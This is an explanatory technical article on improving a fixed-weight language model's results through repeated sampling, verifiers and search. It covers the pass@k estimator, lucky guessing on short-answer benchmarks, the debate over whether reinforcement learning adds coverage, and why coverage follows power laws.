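# Search, repeated sampling and verifiers applied to a language model with fixed weights

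## Getting more from a model without retraining it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which continuation it produces. After training, a user can still get more correct answers from the model by running it more, without changing the weights. The user can draw a hundred answers instead of one, or have the model extend several partial solutions and drop the weak ones, and then use some check to choose the final answer. Researchers call this inference-time scaling or test-time compute (inference means running a trained model).

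Repeated sampling can produce large gains. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one try at each. With a hundred tries per problem, at least one try was right for 70.2%, but somebody still has to find the right program among the hundred.

### Weights, tokens and temperature

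A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program draws one of these words at random according to their probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand random draws, so the same prompt can lead to very different answers.

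A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. If u_i is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

At τ = 1, the words in the toy example keep the probabilities given above. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 to 0.95. At τ = 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. As τ approaches zero, sampling always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt gives the same answer every time.

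A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one model, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because each addition is rounded, a different order gives a slightly different sum. After engineers made the order independent of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

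That kind of accidental variation is far too small to be useful here. Repeated sampling needs answers that differ in substance, because a hundred copies of one wrong answer are no more useful than one. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a smaller Codex model was 0.2 when it had one try and 0.8 when it had a hundred. A higher temperature makes each answer a little worse on average but makes the answers more varied, which helps when only one of the hundred has to be right.

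### Paying once and paying every time

Training and inference cost money in different ways. In training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, measures how much probability it gave to each actual next token, and adjusts all the weights a little to raise that probability. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. The developer pays for training once, and every later user benefits.

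Every token a model reads or writes adds to the cost of inference. For *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) paid $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model. Ten attempts at a problem need roughly ten times the output of one, though they can share some of the preparation. In *CodeMonkeys*, a cheaper model read the whole codebase once per problem, and all ten attempts used what it found. So long as the weights stay fixed, this spending helps only with the problem at hand.

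### Produce, then choose

Nearly every method of this kind has the same two parts. Something produces candidate answers, and something chooses one of them. For a given problem,

P(the answer handed in is correct) = P(at least one candidate is correct) × P(a correct one is chosen, given that there is one)

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one candidate answer is correct, also written pass@k when there are k candidates. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) pairs it with "precision", the ability to identify the correct candidates. *Verified success* is the share of problems for which the submitted answer is correct. It cannot exceed coverage, and the difference between the two, the generation–verification gap, is the share of problems for which the model produced a correct answer but none was selected.

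A *verifier* usually chooses among the attempts. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt without being given the right answer. Some verifiers are ordinary programs, such as proof checkers or unit tests for code. Others are models trained or prompted to judge. The simplest complete method, best-of-n, samples n attempts and returns the one with the highest score.

CodeMonkeys, a system Ehrlich and colleagues built for SWE-bench Verified, illustrates both factors. The benchmark consists of real problem reports from open-source software projects, and a solution is a code edit that passes the project's own tests. The system wrote ten candidate edits for each report, and at least one was correct for 69.8% of the reports. Picking an edit at random would have solved 45.8%. The system instead had the model write tests, kept the three edits that passed the most, and had the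 model write further tests to distinguish between those three. This method solved 57.4%. When a correct edit existed, the system therefore picked one about 82% of the time (57.4 / 69.8 ≈ 0.82), and it lost the remaining 12.4 percentage points by picking incorrect edits.

Sampling more candidates can only raise coverage, but it may make choosing the right answer harder, because the number of plausible wrong answers also grows. A method with high coverage may therefore have much lower accuracy once it has to choose a single answer.

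### What counts as leaving the weights fixed

A method leaves the model's weights fixed if the weight file is identical before and after the run. Drawing more samples, taking a vote among them and searching over partial solutions all pass this test. So does giving the model tools, such as a calculator or a way to run code, because the results come back as text in the prompt. According to Jurafsky and Martin, prompting changes the context and the network's momentary activity but not the weights.

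The same is true of agents that write notes to themselves or to each other. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes Reflexion, a system in which the model writes a comment on why an attempt failed and the program adds that comment to the prompt for the next one. Later attempts may well be better, but the improvement depends entirely on the notes and is lost if someone deletes them.

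Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward) both change the weights, so neither is a fixed-weight method. Training on a search's own outputs also changes the weights. For example, a developer might draw a thousand solutions with fixed weights, keep those that pass the tests, and train on them. The sampling is a fixed-weight method, but the training produces a different model. Wang and colleagues include some reinforcement learning in their review because it teaches models to write longer reasoning, which then uses more computation at inference, so their label is wider than "fixed weights". Running such a model many times after its training still counts as a fixed-weight method.

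Two cases are less clear, and the first is a verifier that was itself trained. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) first fine-tuned a model on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. They then had it write 100 solutions to each problem, labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model on those labels to predict correctness. At test time the first model wrote 100 solutions and the second ranked them. The generator's weights did not change after the first step, so the verifier had no effect on its coverage, and the arrangement belongs with the fixed-weight methods. But the gain did not come from extra sampling alone, because the verifier was trained on about 750,000 labelled solutions and, in most of these experiments, began as a copy of the generator.

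The other case is a system that updates its weights during the test. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) describes the general method, which uses the model's own partial outputs on the problem and feedback from a verifier to adjust the weights before generating more. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, did this on single hard problems with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Their method, TTT-Discover, ran 50 rounds of 512 attempts and trained on the results after each round, which cost about $500 per problem. They compared it with the best of an equal number of attempts (25,600) by the same model with fixed weights.

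On one task, writing fast code for a graphics chip, the fixed-weight model's best program took 5,390 microseconds. The best program from TTT-Discover, which trains a model's weights for a single problem, took 1,161, and the best human entry took 1,371. The gap was much smaller on a 1955 problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, where lower is better. TTT-Discover scored 0.380876 and the fixed-weight model 0.380906, both better than the previous record of 0.380924. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because TTT-Discover also started new attempts from its best earlier solutions, while the fixed-weight attempts all started from scratch. Still, the more than fourfold difference in speed on the first task is a strong reason to distinguish the two kinds of system when reading results.

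*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which a second network proposes small changes to the model's weights for each question, and the system samples several of these changes instead of several texts. This did about as well as ordinary sampling, and often better. The original file doesn't change, but the network that writes each answer has different weights, so the method doesn't count as using fixed weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, concludes that the division between training and inference is giving way to a continuum of how often weights change. That seems right as a description of the field, but the test with the two files still gives a yes or no for any particular run.

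### One long attempt or many

A model can also use extra computation within a single attempt, by reasoning longer before it answers or by trying something, looking at the result and revising. An attempt here means one complete try, however long, so an agent that spends an hour editing and testing a program has made one attempt. Ehrlich and colleagues call making attempts longer "serial" scaling and making more of them "parallel" scaling.

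Practical systems combine repeated attempts with revision within each attempt. CodeMonkeys made ten attempts, and in each one the model could revise its edit and its test over up to eight rounds, using the previous round's error messages. The first few rounds helped a great deal. Beyond that, different ways of splitting the same budget between longer attempts and more attempts gave similar coverage.

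One long attempt and ten separate attempts differed in other respects. Ten attempts need a verifier to choose among them, which one long attempt does not. But a long attempt can get stuck. Once the model had approved a faulty edit, the attempt ended, so a higher limit on rounds made no difference. A fresh attempt is always possible and does not inherit the mistake.

### Early work, 2019 to 2022

Drawing random text from a language model goes back at least to Claude Shannon in 1948, but drawing many texts and keeping the best is much more recent. In 2019 Kulal and colleagues used pass@k to score programs that a model had translated from pseudocode. In 2020 Nichols, Gao and Gomez improved a storytelling model by ranking its samples according to human preferences.

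In July 2021 the Codex paper by Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. Drawing exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy estimate, so they drew 200, counted the correct ones, and computed the chance that a random k of the 200 would include at least one of those. A further-trained version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they chose one of the samples without running the tests, by taking the program with the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5%.

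In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues reported that their trained verifier closed part of that gap in school mathematics. When a verifier with 6 billion weights chose among 100 solutions from a model of the same size, the results were slightly better than those of a fine-tuned model with 175 billion weights that answered once. They estimated that the verifier improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

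In 2022 Li, Choi and colleagues, in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, described a system that wrote up to a million programs for each programming-contest problem. To keep the programs varied, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, and attached random topic tags and difficulty ratings to the prompt. It then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99% of them. That could still leave thousands, so it ran the rest on further machine-generated inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all. In simulated contests against human programmers, it ranked on average within the top 54.3%.

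The best version solved 21.0% of Li and colleagues' development problems with a thousand samples per problem, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million. Taking a thousand times as many samples therefore raised the share solved by 13.2 percentage points.

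## How often at least one of many attempts is right

Li and colleagues submitted at most ten programs per problem, whereas coverage counts every one of the k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one of k attempts is correct) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems in a benchmark. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.996% chance in 1,000.

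Coverage depends on how successes are spread over problems. Suppose a model scores 20% on each of two benchmarks with one attempt per problem. On the first, each attempt has a 20% chance of solving any given problem, and ten attempts bring coverage to 89%. On the second, the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, so coverage stays at 20% however many attempts it makes.

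### Accuracy, votes and verified success

Accuracy is the average of p over the problems, which is the same as pass@1. An invented example shows how much it can differ from the other measures. The right answer to a mathematics problem is 15. A model answers 15 in 20% of its attempts and 12 in 30%, and gives many different numbers in the other half.

Accuracy on this problem is 0.2, and with a hundred attempts, coverage is almost exactly 1. A majority vote, which returns the most common answer, will usually give 12, and more attempts make that mistake more likely. Verified success could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on whether the verifier scores the correct answer, 15, above 12. Selecting the correct answer is difficult in practice too. When Brown and colleagues chose answers by votes and reward models, the results levelled off at around a hundred samples while coverage kept rising.

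Coverage also means little if k is unlimited. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so plain sampling can produce any finite text, including every correct solution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes more generally that, as k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving. It proposes Cover@τ instead, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. The remedy for pass@k itself is to state k and consider whether that many attempts would be practical.

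### Estimating coverage

For N attempts at a problem, of which c are correct, and any k up to N, the standard estimator from the Codex paper is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N. The fraction is the share of sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With N = 10 attempts, c = 2 correct ones and k = 5, there are 252 sets of five, and 56 of them have no correct attempt, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

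Estimating p as 2/10 and putting that into the first formula is simpler, but this method gives results that are too low on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, which would be correct if p were known to be 0.2. But a problem with p = 0.1 or p = 0.3 also produces two successes in ten fairly often. Because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, guessing p too low lowers the estimate more than guessing it too high raises it.

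If p is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67. Ten attempts then produce no successes 11% of the time, one 27%, two 30% and three 20%. Averaged over every possible outcome, the simple method gives 0.59, which is too low. The standard estimator averages exactly the true value, because any five of the ten attempts are themselves five independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^5, and the estimator averages over all such sets. So 0.78 may be too high for this particular problem, but over a benchmark of several hundred problems the errors tend to cancel out.

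The argument assumes independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of test cases for a single program as N, which breaks that assumption. The estimator also cannot show what would happen with more than N attempts. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compares a problem with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.00001. With 256 attempts, each problem will most likely have no successes. With 4,096 attempts, the first has a 98% chance of at least one success and the second a 4% chance.

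### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues ran the founding experiment on coverage in 2024, using five tasks and models that are now long out of date. GSM8K, at primary-school level, and the harder MATH consist of mathematics word problems with short final answers. MiniF2F-MATH requires formal proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. CodeContests requires programs that pass hidden tests, and SWE-bench Lite requires repairs to real software. On the first four tasks, the models made as many as 10,000 independent attempts per problem, each from the same prompt. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code, they made 250.

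| Model | Task | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts per problem, a much weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best system of the time, which solved 43% with one attempt. Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, rose smoothly with the number of attempts on all five tasks, often close to a power law. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct found the listed answer at least once for every problem tested except one, whose listed answer was wrong.

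The Pythia models are the exception. None of them, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, wrote an acceptable program for CodeContests. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. The failures show that repeated sampling cannot be relied on to make a weak model useful at a price people would pay. They do not prove that p is zero, since a problem with p = 0.0003 would still produce no success in 10,000 attempts about 5% of the time.

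### Lucky guesses

Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH is much less impressive than it looks, because many MATH answers are small whole numbers, and a model that generates enough small whole numbers will eventually generate the right one.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the gain such guessing could account for. They ranked the answers in MATH's training set by frequency. Their baseline uses the k most common answers as its k attempts at every test problem, regardless of the problem's content. They applied it to the same 128 test problems that Brown and colleagues had used, and reused the models' original answers.

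The thousand most common answers included the right one for 73% of the problems, while Pythia-160M reached 57% with ten thousand attempts. All eight Pythia models did worse than the list. Llama-3-70B-Instruct did better, with 97% coverage at a thousand attempts, but Yona and colleagues reached 91% with just ten answers from the model followed by 990 from the list. The thousand model answers therefore solved about nine-tenths of the 27% of problems that the list missed, and the ten model answers solved about two-thirds. On a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, the list overtook the models once k was large enough.

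This baseline has an advantage over a model because its thousand guesses are all different, while a model repeats answers. A model that scores below it may therefore still have some skill. The written reasoning is more direct evidence. Yona and colleagues read ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the right answer and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one of the nine, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model derived 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and was marked correct.

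Brown and colleagues had done a similar check and got a very different result. They read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in over 90%. Even on problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of the 12 solutions were valid, excluding three to the problem with the faulty answer key. But that group covered only five problems, and GSM8K is easier than MATH.

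The two checks are compatible, because lucky guesses make up a larger share of correct answers on problems the model rarely solves by reasoning. Suppose a model reasons its way to the answer with probability r, and guesses it 1% of the time when its reasoning fails. Luck then accounts for about 2% of its correct answers if r is 30%, but 91% if r is 0.1%. Large-k coverage on short-answer problems depends heavily on problems of the second kind, so it is weak evidence of ability unless somebody reads the solutions or subtracts a guessing baseline.

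Guessing explains very little when the answer is long and a program can check it. No list of common answers contains a Lean proof of a new theorem or a repair to an unfamiliar codebase. A wrong program can still pass weak tests, but writing one takes more than naming a common number. The rises on SWE-bench Lite and CodeContests are therefore much better evidence that the models can solve the problems than the rise on MATH is. The Pythia models fit this pattern, since they gained a great deal on MATH, where guessing works, and nothing on CodeContests, although their lack of training on code may be enough to explain the zero.

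### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

Since 2025, researchers have also used coverage to test whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model solve problems that its base model (the same model before this training) could not solve even with many attempts, which is disputed. In this training, the model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and an update to the weights makes the successful attempts more likely. Accuracy usually rises a lot. If the training only raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, the base model should match the trained model's coverage when it gets enough attempts.

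Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models were right more often on a single attempt, but somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models became more likely to get at least one right. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

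Yue and colleagues tested for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing helps little. The base model already gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised coverage at every k. They concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

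If every attempt at a training problem fails, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. If one attempt in eight succeeds, coverage at large k has almost no room to rise, since 1 − (7/8)^256 is practically 1. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most training updates therefore go to problems where they cannot add coverage but can still make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, their model's accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

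The same experiments count against the stronger claim that reinforcement learning cannot add anything. During training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When the researchers restricted the updates to problems with no observed success, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

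Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to the measure itself in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They count an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct, and call the resulting measure CoT-Pass@K. A second model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the trained model scored higher than its base model on this measure for every number of attempts k up to 1,024.

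The objection is serious for AIME because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one for about 64% of the problems. Random guessing does not explain the crossings in programming, however. Wen and colleagues also found little difference on two easier benchmarks and no gain on Minerva, and their judge can make mistakes.

Yang tested nine publicly available trained models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, to see whether the crossings were more than noise. Only one model showed a statistically supported crossing, and it was no longer supported after correction for the number of comparisons. Many of these tests were too weak to detect a small loss, so they don't prove that the other crossings were noise. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit in 31% of its answers and its trained version in only 12%,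 which hid a crossing that appeared with a limit of 32,000.

Yang then ran a cleaner test, using the longer limit and 1,060 competition problems that were not in the training data of the first model below.

| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

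The first two crossings are statistically solid, and a small group of problems caused them. Each of the two smaller models failed all 128 attempts at each of 33 problems that its base had solved at least once, and solved only about a dozen that the base had not. On the lost problems, the trained models mostly repeated one wrong answer. The effect of training was uneven. The base model solved each of two problems from the 2024 AIME in 14 of 128 attempts, while after training ProRL solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none.

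On this kind of mathematics, training makes most hard problems easier for the model and a few practically impossible. The base model is the better one to sample from only with dozens of attempts or more and a reliable verifier, and even then its advantage is about two points.

Reinforcement learning can do more on tasks that researchers design to be new to the model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of programming problems on which the base model's coverage was zero even with many attempts. During training, the model earned almost no reward for a long time, then rose abruptly to near-perfect accuracy. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had already learned the component skills kept its lead over the version without reinforcement learning up to 512 attempts. A model without those skills lost its lead by 32 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the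 model needed some earlier examples of combining the skills as well as knowledge of each one. These results show that reinforcement learning can sometimes add solutions, but what it can add depends heavily on what the model learned before.

Agents, which act and see results over many turns, give the clearest recent evidence for new ability outside such artificial tasks. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as k grew, on tasks including programming, tool use and database queries. The trained agents' individual moves were no better on average, but they recovered from mistakes more often. When both models continued from the same faulty state in a programming task, the trained one succeeded 38.5% of the time and the base model 22.9%.

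Such differences are hard to erase by repetition when tasks are long. An agent that needs twenty good moves in a row, each with probability one half, succeeds about once in a million attempts. Training that makes each move somewhat more reliable, or lets the agent recover from a bad one, can make the whole task achievable in a few attempts. But recovery requires extra turns, and when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the trained agents' lead shrank, and on some tasks the base model did better.

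## Why coverage grows as a power law of the number of attempts

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 0.23, every nine extra attempts cut it to about a tenth, and after a hundred attempts it is about four in a trillion. Across a whole benchmark, the share of problems left unsolved falls far more slowly. In the data of Brown and colleagues, it often follows a power law, roughly k^(−α), so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor, which is only about two when α is 0.3.

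Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential curves on individual problems can produce a power law across a benchmark. A benchmark's problems have very different values of p, so their failure rates fall exponentially at very different speeds, and the average of many such curves can be a power law.

### Adding up many exponentials

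Let f(p) be the density of p over the problems, so that a region where f is high contains many problems. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k:

1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, easy problems contribute almost nothing to this integral. For example, all the problems with p above 0.05 together add at most 0.95^k. Only the shape of f near zero matters, so we assume that f(p) ≈ c·p^(α−1) there, for some positive constants c and α. If α is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so the benchmark has many nearly impossible problems.

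For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting z = kp, as Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, do in a short version of the derivation, gives

1 − pass@k ≈ c·k^(−α) ∫₀^∞ z^(α−1) e^(−z) dz = c·Γ(α)·k^(−α)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(α), a constant for fixed α. All the dependence on k is therefore in k^(−α), and the exponent comes from the density of hard problems.

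A rougher argument gives the same exponent. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore close to the share of problems with p below 1/k, which is (c/α)·k^(−α) under the same assumption.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, if the failure rate follows a power law with exponent α at large k, the density of p near zero must behave like p^(α−1). A benchmark with no problems near p = 0 therefore can't produce a power law. For example, if every problem has p of at least 0.05, the failure rate falls at least as fast as 0.95^k.

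The power law must also eventually break down on any real benchmark, because a finite list of problems has a hardest solvable one. Once k is far above 1/p for that problem, the share of problems still unsolved falls exponentially, or stops falling if some problems are unsolvable.

### An invented benchmark and a real one

Suppose p varies across a benchmark's problems according to a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution, which has density 0.3·p^(−0.7) and mean 0.23. The table compares this benchmark with one where every problem has p = 0.23.

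| Attempts | Coverage, Beta(0.3, 1) | Coverage, all p = 0.23 | Share of Beta problems with p below 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 55.9% | 92.7% | 50.1% |
| 100 | 77.5% | almost 100% | 25.1% |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | almost 100% | 12.6% |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | almost 100% | 6.3% |

The two benchmarks have the same accuracy, but after ten attempts at each problem, 44% of the problems in the first benchmark remain unsolved, compared with only 7% in the second. For the first benchmark, c·Γ(α) is 0.897, so the power law gives 0.897 × 10^(−0.3) = 45% unsolved after ten attempts, close to the exact 44%. From there on, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of that benchmark's problems left unsolved.

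*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving the failures takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That is twice as many if α is 1 and about ten times as many if α is 0.3. Under the same power law, coverage can therefore rise quickly over the first attempts and later take far more attempts to improve.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, makes the same comparison for a real model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 MATH problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured success rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

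More attempts can still solve problems that the model almost never solves in a single attempt. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues released. The table shows the share of problems unsolved after a given number of attempts.

| Model and task | 16 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
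|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 33.1% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 19.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 84.2% | 71.3% | 62.1% |

None of these rows follows an exact power law. For the 8B model on MATH, the exponent rises from about 0.39 between 16 and 1,000 attempts to 0.63 after that. For the 70B model, it falls from 0.44 to 0.30. The later MATH figures are weak evidence, since 1.6% is only two problems out of 128. On CodeContests the exponent is about 0.05, so ten times as many attempts remove only about a tenth of the failures.

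Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation on the Pythia models' attempts at the same 128 MATH problems. The distribution of success rates across problems had the predicted shape near zero, and the exponent calculated from it agreed well with the one fitted directly to the coverage curve. Both exponents came from the same attempts, so the agreement confirms the mathematics more than it tests a prediction. The mathematics applies equally to lucky guesses, which account for many of Pythia's correct answers on MATH, so its exponent there partly reflects how common the right answers are.

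Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why difficulty has this shape. One is that benchmark designers deliberately include a wide spread of difficulty. The other is that researchers are more likely to write about a curve that follows a clean power law. On either account, the exponent describes a particular model on a particular benchmark, and there is no reason to expect the same exponent elsewhere.

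More training can also make the curve steeper. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with many different amounts of computation and tested them on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems from the Codex paper. Each extra attempt removed a larger fraction of the remaining failures for models with more training. A formula combining training computation with the number of attempts, fitted to smaller models and at most 32 attempts, was off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the results left out of the fit.

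### Competing formulas for the same curve

Brown and colleagues fitted coverage with

pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers. Since e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small, this becomes the asymptotic law once coverage is high, with b = −α and a = −c·Γ(α). The two differ at small k. In the Beta(0.3, 1) example, the asymptotic law gives 10% coverage for one attempt and the exponential form with the same constants gives 41%, while the true value is 23%. The exponential form at least has the advantage that it can never fall below zero or rise above one.

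It also implies that if a problem takes about 1/p attempts and we define its difficulty as log(1/p), that difficulty follows a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. *DecompRL* (2026) suggests this may be because a problem can be hard in several separate ways, and the worst of them determines its overall difficulty. The fit alone is little evidence for this explanation, because other distributions produce almost the same curve.

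Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, started from a model of memory instead. The imagined system has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, with a failure probability that varies from problem to problem according to a Beta distribution. Averaging over the problems gives an exact formula for every k, including small ones. If p follows Beta(α, β), it is

pass@k = A × [1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)]

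B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to one, and A is a ceiling that allows for problems the model cannot solve. At large k the expression in square brackets approaches one, with the gap shrinking as k^(−α). Levi's fits to the curves of Brown and colleagues gave exponents of around 0.35. The formula does not depend on memory, since any process with the same distribution of success rates would produce the same coverage.

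Levi also fitted the curves by assuming instead that all problems are equally hard but successive attempts increasingly repeat one another. Then k attempts count as only 1 + 2^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ) independent ones. With κ = 0.5, a hundred attempts count as about 19 and ten thousand as about 199. This matched the data well too, so we can't tell from the shape of a coverage curve which explanation is right.

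Brown and colleagues sampled their attempts independently. Success rates differed enormously between problems, which rules out equal difficulty. The spread of difficulty is therefore the better explanation for independent sampling, though Levi's second formula may suit attempts that build on each other.

### Problems the model may never solve

If some of the problems have p = 0, coverage levels off below 100%. A limit on answer length can make success impossible, as can a faulty test that rejects every program, even though sampling can in principle produce any solution. A problem with p = 10^(−30) has the same effect in practice.

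A small sample cannot distinguish such a plateau from a very slow rise. If the hardest problems had p = 0.000001 instead of zero, the model would solve about 0.1% of them in 1,000 attempts each, but nearly all in ten million.

On CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had no success in 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 problems. When Singh and Singh set the success probability p to zero for those problems, they calculated that 71.3% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. A standard correction, which adds half a success to each problem's count, gave 67.8%. The choice of how to treat problems with no successes therefore changed the result by 3.5 points, and it matters more at larger k.

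Singh and Singh proved a more general limit. With n attempts per problem, the counts of successes determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. But multiplying out (1 − p)^k produces powers of p up to p^k, so calculating coverage for k above n usually requires averages that the data do not contain. Adding more problems makes the known averages more precise but doesn't supply the missing ones. For example, with n = 1, two benchmarks can both show 20% accuracy but have very different coverage after ten attempts.

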